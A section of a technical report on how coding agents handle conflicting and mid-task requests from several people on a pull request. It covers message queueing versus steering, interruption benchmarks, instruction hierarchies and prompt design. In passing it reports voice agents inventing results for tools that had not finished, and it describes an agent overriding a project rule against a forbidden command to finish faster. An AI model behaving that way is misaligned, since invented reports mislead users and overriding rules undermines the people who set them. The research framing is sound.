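If the agent is halfway through, it may have changed the number to 30 and lengthened the time limit in an existing test to allow for the longer wait, but not yet updated the documentation. If it only changes the number back to 10, the test is left with a longer time limit than it needs. Stopping there without undoing anything would be worse, because the code would match neither person's request. The agent has to find all the edits it made for Ana and undo only those.

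If the agent has already pushed the change, it has to restore the 10 in a new commit, as with the separate runs discussed earlier. It should mention this on the pull request, since a colleague may already have tested the version with 30. It could also reasonably check whether Ben knew about the change when he wrote.

### Holding a message or inserting it

A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and giving its final answer. One turn can include dozens of calls to the model, with tool calls in between. The harness can hold a new message that arrives mid-turn until the turn ends, or insert it into the conversation before the next call to the model. Insertion is called "steering" in many products.

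A message that arrives while a tool is running has to wait before it can be added to the context. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps, adds waiting messages after the running tools return their results and before the next call to the model, so that every tool call in the history keeps its result. The delay matters if the running tool is pushing Ana's change, because the model then sees Ben's message only after the push, even though he sent it before the push finished.

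According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's interactive mode, a message sent while tools are running reaches Claude by default as soon as those tools finish, within the same turn. Messages still waiting when the turn ends are sent in the order the person typed them. Most commands wait until the turn ends. A message stays grey on the screen until Claude starts responding to it, and the person can take it back before it is sent. Pressing Esc interrupts the turn but doesn't clear the queue, so any waiting messages are sent immediately.

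Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the user choose when a new instruction is delivered. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a mid-2026 guide to the command-line version, pressing Enter inserts the instruction into the current turn and pressing Tab holds it for the next one. The desktop app may work differently. In the forum post *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports that a message sent as steering, meant for the current turn, took effect only after that turn had finished. This is one person's observation, but it suggests that a button's label doesn't reliably indicate when the model will read a message.

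GitHub has chosen opposite defaults for two of its products. The Copilot SDK, a kit for building programs around Copilot's agent, holds each message and then gives it a full turn of its own, unless the developer asks for "immediate" delivery. The command-line version of Copilot has no separate queue and treats anything a person types during a task as steering for that task.

Other companies have moved towards insertion. *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that Amp's coding agent now receives messages at the next opportunity instead of at the end of its turn. Amp says the agent therefore acts on feedback sooner and wastes less time on unnecessary checks, but gives no measurements. For people who find this too abrupt, Amp suggests writing "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...", which in effect asks them to indicate when a task is separate.

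### The errors each method invites

Holding a message until the agent finishes makes it likely that the agent will act on stale instructions. The agent finishes raising the timeout, and perhaps pushes the change, before it reads that Ben wanted 10. Similar problems occur in a longer queue because the agent works on each message without seeing later ones. If Ana's request for 30 seconds is second in the queue and Ben's objection is third, the agent will make the change and then reverse it. Replit, a coding platform, lets people edit, delete and reorder queued messages, which would solve this if someone noticed the conflict in time.

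Insertion lets the agent see a correction before it does more damage, but it also interrupts unfinished work with every other kind of message. The agent may drop what it was doing, or treat a separate task as a detail of the current one. Copilot's command-line version seems especially prone to the second mistake because it considers each new prompt in the context of the current task. If the agent received Ana's changelog request while writing Ben's test, it might write a changelog entry about the test.

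Some harnesses also deliver several messages at once. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, joins messages sent as steering but delivers queued messages one at a time. In OpenClaw's example, four users write while the agent is running a tool, and by default the agent gets all four messages together. Joining messages makes it easier for the agent to blend them, even if the harness keeps each author's name attached.

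GitHub advises Copilot SDK developers to hold most messages and insert one only to correct the agent when it is actively doing the wrong thing. It warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make a turn worse, and suggests stopping the turn and starting again for a large change of direction. This advice is sensible for one person at a keyboard, who knows whether a message is a correction. On a pull request, the harness would have to infer that from Ben's comment, or have a model do it.

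On pull requests, the products described earlier mostly avoid this situation by giving each mention its own run or session. When the runs follow one another, the effect is the same as holding each new request until the current one is finished.

### What happened when users changed their minds

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) measured how well agents adapt to a message inserted mid-task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. The agents click and type in web pages and don't edit code.

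The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each task in three ways and checked the results by hand. In an addition, the later message supplies a detail missing from the opening request. In a revision, it corrects a mistake in the opening request. In a retraction, it removes an extra condition from the opening request. The opening request and the later message together always mean the same as the original task, so the correct final result is known.

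To choose the moment of interruption, the researchers first let the agent carry out the opening request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the same run up to 60 per cent of that length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. An agent succeeds only if it achieves what the user finally wants. For N tasks, the success rate after k further actions is

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ k) / N

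where τ is the number of actions the agent needed after the interruption to succeed. Plotted against k, this shows how quickly agents adapt as well as how often.

Most agents adapt to a new request quickly or not at all. Success rates climb until about the tenth action and then level off. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had succeeded in about 50 per cent of the addition tasks by the tenth action and 55 per cent by the thirtieth.

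The next table compares final success with the message and without it, in per cent. The runs without it had the same opening request, and the researchers judged them by the same final goal. The percentages are calculated from the published counts of tasks that succeeded in both runs, in one or in neither. (The appendix defines two of these categories the opposite way from the main text, but only the main text's definition fits the curves.)

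| Model | Addition, with / without | Revision, with / without | Retraction, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

The revision tasks give the clearest evidence, because agents almost never complete them without using the message. The retraction tasks give weaker evidence, because Opus completed 30 per cent of them without the message, although the researchers meant every message to be necessary. Messages also did some harm. Each model completed between 5 and 10 retraction tasks without the message but failed them with it, though some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

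These figures don't show how much the interruption hurt performance, because some of the tasks may have been too hard even without it. Measuring its effect would take a third set of runs in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start. The models are also at least a generation old.

The researchers also split the missing information across up to three messages of mixed kinds. Opus succeeded in 5 per cent of tasks with no message, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so these figures don't show that interrupting it more often helps. The single-message tests above are a fairer comparison for the three-message result, because the agent ends up with all the information in both. Opus scored 42 per cent with three messages, against 52 to 55 per cent in those tests, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 21 per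 cent, against 26 to 30. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well in both. The opening requests in the three-message test were also further from what the user actually wanted, so the number of messages may not fully explain the lower scores.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption arrived, and report that large models handle later interruptions better while smaller models handle them worse. Opus improved from 47 per cent when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57 per cent when it came four fifths of the way through. The claim about smaller models is unreliable, because three of the four rows for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's in every column, which looks like a copying error.

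Adapting to a new message can mean changing work already done, as two runs of the same task show. The user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University was quicker. After the agent had entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point, the user said that the trip would start from Randyland, a museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent registered the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it compared the wrong routes. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

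A coding agent can make the same mistake with Ben's comment. It may correctly reply that the timeout will stay at 10 but leave in place a test it generated two minutes earlier that still waits 30 seconds. Zou and colleagues' method would also work for coding, since researchers could replay a run up to the edit or the push, insert Ben's comment and have software check the repository afterwards.

### Going back to unfinished work

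Every message in InterruptBench changes the task, but an agent also has to return to its work after answering a side question that doesn't. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial voice agents, which can listen while they speak. A simulated user interrupted each agent while it was reading out a report of five items. In 20 conversations per agent, the user asked it to pause and came back later. In another 20, the user asked a follow-up question.

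On average, the agents resumed the report in 74 per cent of conversations after a pause and 49 per cent after a question. All five did worse after a question, although they answered every question and had explicit instructions to resume. OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0 fell from 100 to 90 per cent, and its Realtime 1.5 fell from 80 to 30. He and colleagues suggest that a pause signals that the report will continue, while a question gives the agent a new goal alongside the old one.

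In other conversations, the user made five requests and then changed something while the agent's tools were still running. When the user changed nothing, the agents delivered all five results 80 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, each has a success rate of about 95.6 per cent, which gives the expected rates in this table.

| Change | Results due | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
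| User asks for one result first | 5 | 80% | 68% |
| User withdraws one request | 4 | 84% | 74% |
| User adds one request | 6 | 77% | 59% |

With 100 conversations in each row, the gap for added requests is the least likely to be due to chance. The agents usually reported the result of the added request (in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the agent) and lost one of the older requests. When a request was withdrawn, GPT Live 1.0 still reported its result in 12 of 20 conversations. After a request was changed, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes reported invented results for tools that hadn't finished.

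This is only indirect evidence about coding agents. Part of the difficulty comes from speech, because a voice agent has to know how much of its report the user heard before interrupting. The tools were simulated, with fixed running times, and one person made all the requests. More importantly, unlike a half-spoken report, a coding agent's unfinished work leaves a record in the repository, where the agent can check which files it has changed and which tests fail.

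The results are more relevant to what a coding agent tells people than to the code it changes. If Ana interrupts with a question while the agent is summarizing its work on the timeout, the test and the changelog, the code changes are safe, but the agent may answer her and never finish the summary. Ben then wouldn't learn what happened to his request.

### Training a model on mid-task messages

Most of the remedies so far are in the harness, but developers can also train models on conversations that contain interruptions. *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026) describes a general-purpose model trained this way for long tasks, including coding. The training examples include clarifications, corrected facts, new priorities, new files, changes of method or deadline, orders to pause, resume or cancel, questions about progress, and unrelated side questions. The model is meant to decide what a message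 changes, what remains valid and how to continue, without starting over or adding every message to its final report.

The developers treat a message that leaves the required outcome unchanged, such as a clarification or a new priority, as an update to the current task. A message that changes the objective or what the agent must deliver starts a new task, which keeps any finished work that is still valid. Ben's "keep the timeout at 10" would start a new task because it reverses the outcome Ana asked for. The agent would keep what it had learned about the client's code and discard the edit.

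Apodex's harness supports this with a task board, a list of jobs stored outside the conversation. Each entry records which other entries it depends on and whether it is open, in progress, resolved or cancelled. When a message overturns something, the agent is supposed to invalidate only the entries that depend on it. If the board contained "set the timeout to 30", "adjust the test limit to match" and "update the changelog", the agent would respond to Ben's comment by cancelling the first two and keeping the changelog entry. The agent normally can't give its final answer while any entry is unresolved. This should make omissions less likely, provided the agent put the request on the board.

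New messages wait in a queue until just before the next call to the model. The user can change or withdraw a message while it waits. The harness confirms delivery only once the message is in the text the model will read, which is a stricter signal than Copilot's eyes emoji. If the lead agent is waiting for reports from helper agents, a message can wake it while the helpers keep working.

The Apodex Team designed the system this way, but the gains it reports don't show whether the training on interruptions worked, because the agent gets its whole task at the start of each test. On APEX-Agents, a set of long office tasks, the model working alone scored 34.4, up from 16.5 for the previous version, and a team of agents scored 38.5. On GDPval, which compares finished professional work, the single agent scored 69.5 and the team of agents 78.8. A separate assessment of how the agent works grades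 six abilities, such as keeping track of a long task and correcting mistakes, but doesn't grade how it handles a user's interruptions.

The list of training messages also covers different effects a message can have on the task, but doesn't mention messages from a second person. This matters on a pull request, where several people can comment. A model trained on these messages might learn to recognise "keep the timeout at 10" as a change of objective without learning to check whether Ben may change an objective that Ana set.

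## Why does a model follow the wrong request?

If an agent raises the timeout to 30 when it should have followed Ben, it may have missed his comment, decided that Ana's took priority, or chosen correctly and then failed to act on its choice. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) trace these failures to three stages, in which the model must identify the instructions in its context, work out which ones apply, and write a response that follows only those. The timeout ends up at 30 whichever stage fails, so finding the cause takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

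Five main factors may lead a model to follow the wrong request: training with only one user, requests of equal rank, the order of the requests, the length of the context, and the wording. None of the experiments described here gave a coding agent conflicting requests from several people. Some used coding agents that served one person, and others used several instructions but little or no coding.

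### Training with one user

Companies usually turn a text predictor into an assistant in two steps, and Yang and colleagues argue that both assume a single user. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the example reply, training makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over many examples:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

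Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the example's next token. The prompt x contains everything anyone has written, usually under one user role, and the model has only one reply to imitate.

In preference training, people choose between pairs of replies, and a second model learns to score replies so that the preferred ones score higher. With y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the other and r for the score, training maximizes

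log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The assistant then learns to write replies that score well.

Suppose half the people making these choices agree with Ana and prefer a reply that sets the timeout to 30, while the other half agree with Ben and prefer 10. The best-fitting scores for the two replies are equal, because σ(0) is 0.5, which matches the even split. The scores would also be equal if nobody cared about the timeout and everyone had tossed a coin, so we can't tell from the scores that people want different things.

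But a single score can still account for users' ranks, because it depends on the prompt, which can include people's names, their ranks and a rule for using them. If enough training prompts included these, and people preferred replies that followed the rule, a single score could teach the model to side with Ben. A shortage of training examples with several users is therefore a more likely problem than the single score. The best models in Muses-Bench already apply a stated ranking most of the time, so their training was enough for that, whatever it contained.

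Yang and colleagues base their argument on how developers build models and don't test it by experiment. A direct test would train two copies of a model and include conversations with several users in the training data of only one. The nearest substitute is to change the number of people in the conversation. As the argument predicts, all four models Yang and colleagues tested scheduled meetings better when one organizer spoke for everybody.

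Their access test gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 6.6 over one with just the person trying to get restricted information. GPT-5.2, as noted earlier, was less protective in the one-person conversation. If a lack of multi-user training were the whole explanation, both models should have done worse with more people. Neither test used coding agents.

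### Requests of equal rank

An instruction hierarchy, such as the one OpenAI trains its models to follow, ranks message roles to determine which instruction wins when two conflict. Kariyappa and Suh define the instructions in force as

active = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranking one

If the system prompt forbids changes to the changelog, it overrides Ana's 10:09 request. But her request for 30 seconds and Ben's for 10 both stay active, because they have equal rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in group chats, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members all share the user role.

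Models have also often failed to follow the hierarchy where it does apply. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put one formatting rule in the system message and a conflicting one in the user message, such as "at least 300 words" against "less than 50 words". They tested six models on 1,200 prompts, made by combining 100 writing tasks with six pairs of rules and trying each pair both ways round. With only one rule present, the models obeyed it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When the rules conflicted, they obeyed the system message's rule and not the user's in 10 to 46 per cent of cases, averaged over several versions of the prompts.

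Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but the best result was only 63.8 per cent, from GPT-4o on short prompts. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4o had a lower average than GPT-4o mini. All six models are now old.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in the coding agents Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each of its 32 tasks contains a single contradiction between two of three sources: the user's request, the system prompt and the project's documentation. The agents received no rule for choosing between sources, so the results show their default preferences rather than their mistakes. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent followed the first source named, as judged by a language model.

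| Model | User over system prompt | System prompt over documentation | User over documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7 | 88.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 95.7 |

With so few tasks, differences of a few points mean little. The clearest pattern is that all eight models usually gave the project's documentation the lowest priority. A team that writes "the maintainer decides" in its conventions file is relying on the source these models followed least. Models might follow that rule more or less often than they followed the documentation in the test, because it contradicts Ana's request less directly than the test's instructions contradicted each other.

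A model that ranks two roles well can still struggle to rank more levels. Zhang and colleagues gave models short Python problems with 12 style instructions, all in one message and each tagged with its own priority. They also used longer instruction-following tasks drawn from agent applications. An answer passed only if it followed every instruction that should have taken priority, and any code had to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7 per cent overall, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as refusing to reveal a system prompt.

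The strict scoring makes the models look worse at each choice than they were. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9 per cent of the Python problems, each of which had six winning style instructions. If failures were independent and the code always worked, it followed each winning instruction about 92 per cent of the time. The disagreement between Ana and Ben is much simpler than these problems, since it involves one number and two people. But it is hard because the model may not know who has priority, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied every priority.

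More recent experiments give mixed evidence on how much roles matter. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that a system prompt differs from a user's message in its place in the input, its role, and the words that identify its source. They varied these separately in 1,080 scenarios involving choices such as which tool to call first or where to write a file. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations.

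OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to rank instructions by role. When a later instruction contradicted an opening developer instruction, the model followed the opening one in 76 per cent of the replies that followed either. Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, followed an opening system instruction in 35 to 37 per cent of such replies. If replies that followed neither instruction are included, the figures fall to 51 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and about 30 per cent for Qwen. This fits the idea that training on a hierarchy works, but the two model families also differ in their chat formats and the rest of their training.

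In the tool and file tasks, which most resemble coding work, models followed an instruction at the start over a competing one less often when it was in the system or developer role than when it was labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. Chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of being next to those descriptions.

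### First or last

If rank doesn't settle a conflict between requests, their order might. A model that generates text from left to right represents each token using only that token and the ones before it. Early tokens can therefore influence how the model represents all later ones, but the final tokens of the prompt can influence only the text it generates.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained to recall lists. A model that processed text in one direction recalled the first items almost perfectly and tended to list them first. A model that read the whole input in both directions showed no such preference. The study links the opposite preference, for the last items, to training data in which the model mostly needs recent information. These experiments measured recall, though, and a model can remember a request without following it.

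Laddha and colleagues tested obedience directly by swapping the order of two contradictory instructions without changing their wording. They put the instructions either in one message or in separate messages. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the first instruction, out of those that followed either one. The ranges cover the different model sizes, with and without reasoning.

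| Model family | Both in one message | In separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90 | 25–48 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95 | 23–63 |
| gpt-oss | 75–76 | 53 |

When conflicting instructions appeared in one message, the model followed the first one most of the time in all 26 configurations. When they appeared in separate messages, this preference weakened in every configuration, and in 16 the model followed the later instruction more often than the first. Which instruction the model favors therefore depends on both the model and how the harness divides the text into messages.

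The difference could affect how a model behaves in the designs described earlier. Claude Code Action puts the whole discussion into one prompt, where Ana's 30 comes before Ben's 10. A queue delivers each comment as a separate message. The same model might then be more likely to choose 30 with Claude Code Action and 10 with a queue, although the comments are identical.

The position of the task also matters. Qwen 3 models chose the later instruction 17 to 29 points less often when both instructions came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction to it. In Claude Code Action's prompt, the trigger comment follows the discussion, so at 10:09 both remarks about the timeout come before the task.

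Order influences which instruction a model follows but doesn't determine it. When three or five instructions conflicted, predicting the instruction that usually won in each arrangement was correct for only 44 to 70 per cent of replies, depending on the configuration. Most of the instructions were single lines without names or times, and Laddha and colleagues tested no closed models. Ben's name, the time of his comment and a statement that he is the maintainer could all weaken the effect of order.

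Google's Gemma 4 also favours what comes first, but *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that the strength of this bias varied about fivefold with the headings, wording and cues around the text. Stating a priority may not remove an order effect. In tests reported in *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), models received an image and a contradictory description. When told to trust the image, they still showed 89 to 145 per cent of the original order effect. These tests involved conflicting evidence rather than conflicting instructions, so they are only weak evidence of what would happen if a team told an agent to trust Ben.

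Order can also affect which requests a model leaves out when none of them conflict. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models up to 500 instructions to include particular words. When given 500 instructions, the best models followed 68 per cent of them. The models tended to follow earlier instructions more often than later ones. If this carried over to a long pull request, a model would be most likely to leave out the requests near the end of a list.

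### Long contexts

The changelog request is three words long. By the time the agent acts on it, the context may also contain the rest of the discussion, several source files and pages of test output. At each step, a model's attention mechanism divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in the context, so added text can take weight away from the request. A well-trained model can give irrelevant text almost no weight, so a long context needn't cause mistakes. Old requests are harder to ignore than test output because they look just like current ones.

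Ding and colleagues compared coding-agent runs of different lengths. The share of tasks in which the agent met every applicable requirement generally fell as the number of turns rose, except with Claude Opus 4.5, which did about as well in long runs. They call this decline "context fatigue", but they did not control run length, so the decline may have other causes. Harder tasks take more turns, and a longer run can trigger more of the conditional requirements, where missing any one fails the task.

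A controlled test would keep the task fixed and change only the rest of the context. Jo came close to this in a very small test that asked one question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash your car. With a ten-line prompt telling it to work through the situation and the goal before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly said "drive" in all 20 runs. Jo then put the same reasoning method into an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

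This can't be attributed to length alone, because the long prompt also included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it had reasoned. Jo blames these competing instructions, but the experiment didn't include a long prompt without them. Laddha and colleagues varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12 while controlling prompt length and found no consistent effect across model families, though they used only ten sets of instructions.

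Competition from outdated information may matter more than the amount of text. Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information makes newer information harder to recall. According to Jo's review, Wang and Sun (2025) found that models' retrieval accuracy falls by roughly the same amount each time this interference doubles. Telling the models to focus helped only slightly.

This is the closest laboratory equivalent to an agent that acts on a stale instruction. If a team changes a timeout from 10 to 30, then to 20, and then back to 10, all four values remain in the conversation and the agent must use the last one. Ten thousand tokens of unrelated test output might do less harm than the three outdated values. None of these studies compared the two in a coding agent, although replaying one task with different histories would be an easy way to do so.

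Long contexts can therefore contribute to mistakes in several ways, and shortening them helps only if the harness removes the right text. The outdated timeouts are in the old comments, so cutting the test output doesn't remove them. Cutting the comments does, but may also remove Ben's reason for wanting 10.

### Wording and plausibility

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear rule may favour assertive wording, roles that appear often, or whichever account dominates the conversation. On a pull request, the agent might then follow "@agent the timeout MUST be 30" instead of Ben's calmer comment. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't test it.

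Better evidence suggests that claims of status influence models. According to a review by Laddha and colleagues, Geng and colleagues found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" inside a user message influenced models more than the system role did. The review also describes a 2026 experiment by Kumar and Chopra, who added a note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. Seven of the eight models then gave up between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. Claude Sonnet 4.5's partial reliance on job titles, described earlier, also supports this.

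An agent that took Ana's word that Ben had approved, as in the earlier example, would be making a similar mistake. Reynolds distinguishes the source entitled to direct an action from the text that changes the response. Ana's claim could change the response without giving her any right to override Ben.

The content of a request can also give it an advantage, whoever makes it. Geng and colleagues measured this by putting two opposite rules in a user message without saying which had priority, and trying them in both orders. If R₁ is the share of replies that follow only the first rule and R₂ the share that follow only the second, the bias is

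(R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

A value of 0 means the model has no preference, and 1 or −1 means it always chooses the same rule. For example, if an agent set the timeout to 10 in 60 per cent of runs and to 30 in 20 per cent, and did something else in the rest, its bias towards 10 would be (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 0.5. Geng and colleagues found that models strongly preferred some kinds of rule, even when the researchers gave the other rule priority.

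A test of whether an agent respects the maintainer can mislead if the agent favors one value for other reasons. Ten seconds might be more common in the code the model learned from, or easier to choose because it needs no edit. The agent would then appear to obey Ben while ignoring who he was. To rule this out, the test has to have Ben ask for 30 and Ana for 10 in half the runs. Laddha and colleagues took a similar precaution in their main comparison, where each option came from each source equally often.

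There is much less evidence on whether detailed requests beat short ones. Geng and colleagues added realistic detail to both rules in their prompts and saw similar failures. Laddha and colleagues placed instructions inside longer, realistic text for 50 of their tool and file scenarios. The gpt-oss models then followed an opening developer instruction over a competing one 15 to 30 points less often, while the Qwen models changed in both directions. This suggests that surrounding text can obscure an instruction, but both studies treated the competing instructions alike, so neither tested a detailed request against a short one.

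These experiments also didn't compare an easy request with a hard one while holding everything else equal. If agents do favour easy work, they might skip Ben's test, which takes effort, and do only the half of his comment that requires no edit. Shorter reasoning about each request, discussed in the section on doing several requests together, would have the same result, so you couldn't tell from the finished code which explanation was right.

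### Overlooking and overriding

*CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes between a coding agent overlooking an instruction and overriding it. An agent overlooks an instruction when it writes code without taking the instruction into account. It overrides one when it gives priority to something else, such as the patterns in nearby code or finishing the task quickly. Sharma calls overlooking "instruction omission". We use "omission" more broadly here, to include requests that the agent read and considered but left out.

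In one of Sharma's examples, the instruction file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids the command "npm run compile". An agent fixing a failing test may run the command anyway because it is common in similar projects. This counts as overlooking the rule if the rule played no part in the agent's decision, and as overriding it if the agent considered the rule but decided that compiling was the quickest way to finish. Sharma based the distinction on exploratory conversations with an agent about tasks like this, not on a controlled test, and doesn't estimate how common each case is.

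Sharma ran a larger test of a system that turns written rules into automatic checks and reports each violation to the agent. On 300 coding tasks, agents followed 88.3 per cent of the rules when they received these reports, compared with 67.0 per cent when they had only the written instructions. Agents were therefore capable of following many of the rules they broke. The reports may have reminded agents of rules they had overlooked or made the rules harder to override, but the improvement doesn't show which happened.

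A model's reply occasionally helps to show whether it missed the relevant information or had it and still went wrong. In the *Control Illusion* tests, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the conflict between the two rules in 20.3 per cent of its replies. Even in those replies, it followed the lower-priority rule 37.7 per cent of the time and the higher-priority rule only 30.7 per cent. In one of Jo's runs, the model correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash, but it had already begun its reply with "Short answer: Walk".

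A model that follows one of two conflicting instructions usually gives no sign of the conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, at most 2.92 per cent of such replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, judging by a search for typical phrases. An agent that behaved this way would set the timeout to 30 without mentioning Ben's comment, so he could not tell whether the agent had read it.

An evaluator could ask the agent to list every request before it starts. If Ben's test isn't on the list, the agent probably overlooked it. If the test is on the list but not in the code, the agent knew about it and failed later. But writing the list might remind the agent to do the work, so the evaluator can't use these runs to measure how often agents overlook requests when they don't write a list.

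### From causes to errors

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each cause can produce each of the five errors. "Tested" means researchers changed the cause and observed the error or a close equivalent. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a related task or from a comparison that doesn't isolate the cause. "Conjectural" means the connection is plausible but has neither kind of evidence. None of the "tested" entries comes from a coding agent serving several people.

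Some of the indirect entries are weak. The evidence on blending comes mainly from Song and colleagues' test with a second speaker. That test also added text, so it appears under two causes. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Geometry of Prompting* that tasks can interfere with each other in a model's internal representations. This interference could cause blending, but they didn't test whether details move from one request to another.

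Misdelivery has only conjectural entries because, as noted earlier, the harness rather than the model may have caused the recorded cases.

| Error | One-user training | Equal rank | Position | Length | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection error | Indirect | Indirect | Tested | Indirect | Tested for claims of status; otherwise conjectural |
| Omission | Conjectural | Conjectural | Indirect | Indirect | Conjectural |
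| Blending | Indirect | Conjectural | Conjectural | Indirect | Conjectural |
| Stale instruction | Conjectural | Conjectural | Indirect | Indirect | Conjectural |
| Misdelivery | Conjectural | Conjectural | Conjectural | Conjectural | Conjectural |

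## How can the context show the agent which request to follow?

A team that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the text that the harness writes around each request. The lightest change is to label the comments, and the strongest is to start a fresh context with a single request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes three stages: identifying the instructions, working out which ones apply, and carrying them out. These changes mostly help with the first two. They help less with the third, and they don't make the model better at a task such as writing a retry test.

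### The example before and after

A harness that pasted in only the text of the comments would give the 10:09 run a prompt like this:

```
You are a coding agent working on a pull request that adds
retries to the HTTP client. Comments so far:

@agent raise the timeout from 10 to 30 seconds
@agent keep the timeout at 10 and add a test for the retry path
we should rename this class some day
@agent update the changelog

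Carry out the request.
```

"The request" in this prompt could mean any of four requests. The prompt doesn't show that Ana wrote two of the mentions, that Ben maintains the client, or whether an earlier run has already written the test.

The next prompt includes every change that keeps the other comments in view. It is written for a case where Ben and Chloe commented on lines of the client code. Only the trigger comment is the task, and Ben's mention started a separate run that has finished.

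```
Task c4, from Ana: update the changelog.
Do only this task. The comments below are background.

<who_decides>
HTTP client: Ben (maintainer)
Changelog: anyone with write access
</who_decides>

<comments>
<comment id="c1" author="Ana" time="10:02" thread="general"
 status="replaced by c2">
@agent raise the timeout from 10 to 30 seconds
</comment>
<comment id="c2" author="Ben" time="10:05" thread="client.py, line 40"
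 status="done: timeout is 10, retry test added">
@agent keep the timeout at 10 and add a test for the retry path
</comment>
<comment id="c3" author="Chloe" time="10:07" thread="client.py, line 12"
 status="not addressed to the agent">
we should rename this class some day
</comment>
<comment id="c4" author="Ana" time="10:09" thread="general"
 status="current task">
@agent update the changelog
</comment>
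</comments>

If the comments disagree about something you need to know,
follow who_decides. Your task is c4: update the changelog.
```

If the team's rule were that every mention counts as a request, and no earlier run had handled Ben's comment, the task lines would list three requests and the status of Ben's would be "open".

| Change | Errors it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Label author, time, thread and status | Stale instructions; blending | Which comments are tasks |
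| Mark one comment as the task | Selection errors | Tasks that refer to other comments, such as "finish this off" |
| Restate the task at the end | Omissions after a long context | A task that the harness identified wrongly |
| List who decides what | Siding with the wrong person | Requests that an earlier run has already completed |
| Remove the other comments | Selection errors, blending and stale instructions | Tasks that need the removed text |
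| Start a fresh context | The same, plus leftovers from earlier work | Repeated work, unless the harness passes on each request's status |
| Store the reply address in software | Misdelivery | A reply with the wrong content |

The table shows what each change is meant to do. The evidence that it works is uneven.

### Labels and tags

In the second prompt, the timestamps show that Ben was answering Ana, and the thread label shows which class Chloe meant. The status label keeps the agent from writing Ben's test twice.

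Claude Code Action already supplies each comment's author and time. It is harder to supply a request's status, such as whether it is done or has been replaced. Software can record that Ben's run has finished, but a person or a model has to recognise that "keep the timeout at 10" replaces Ana's request. A wrong status can also be worse than none. If the harness marked Ben's test as done even though his run had crashed, a model that relied on the label would have no reason to check.

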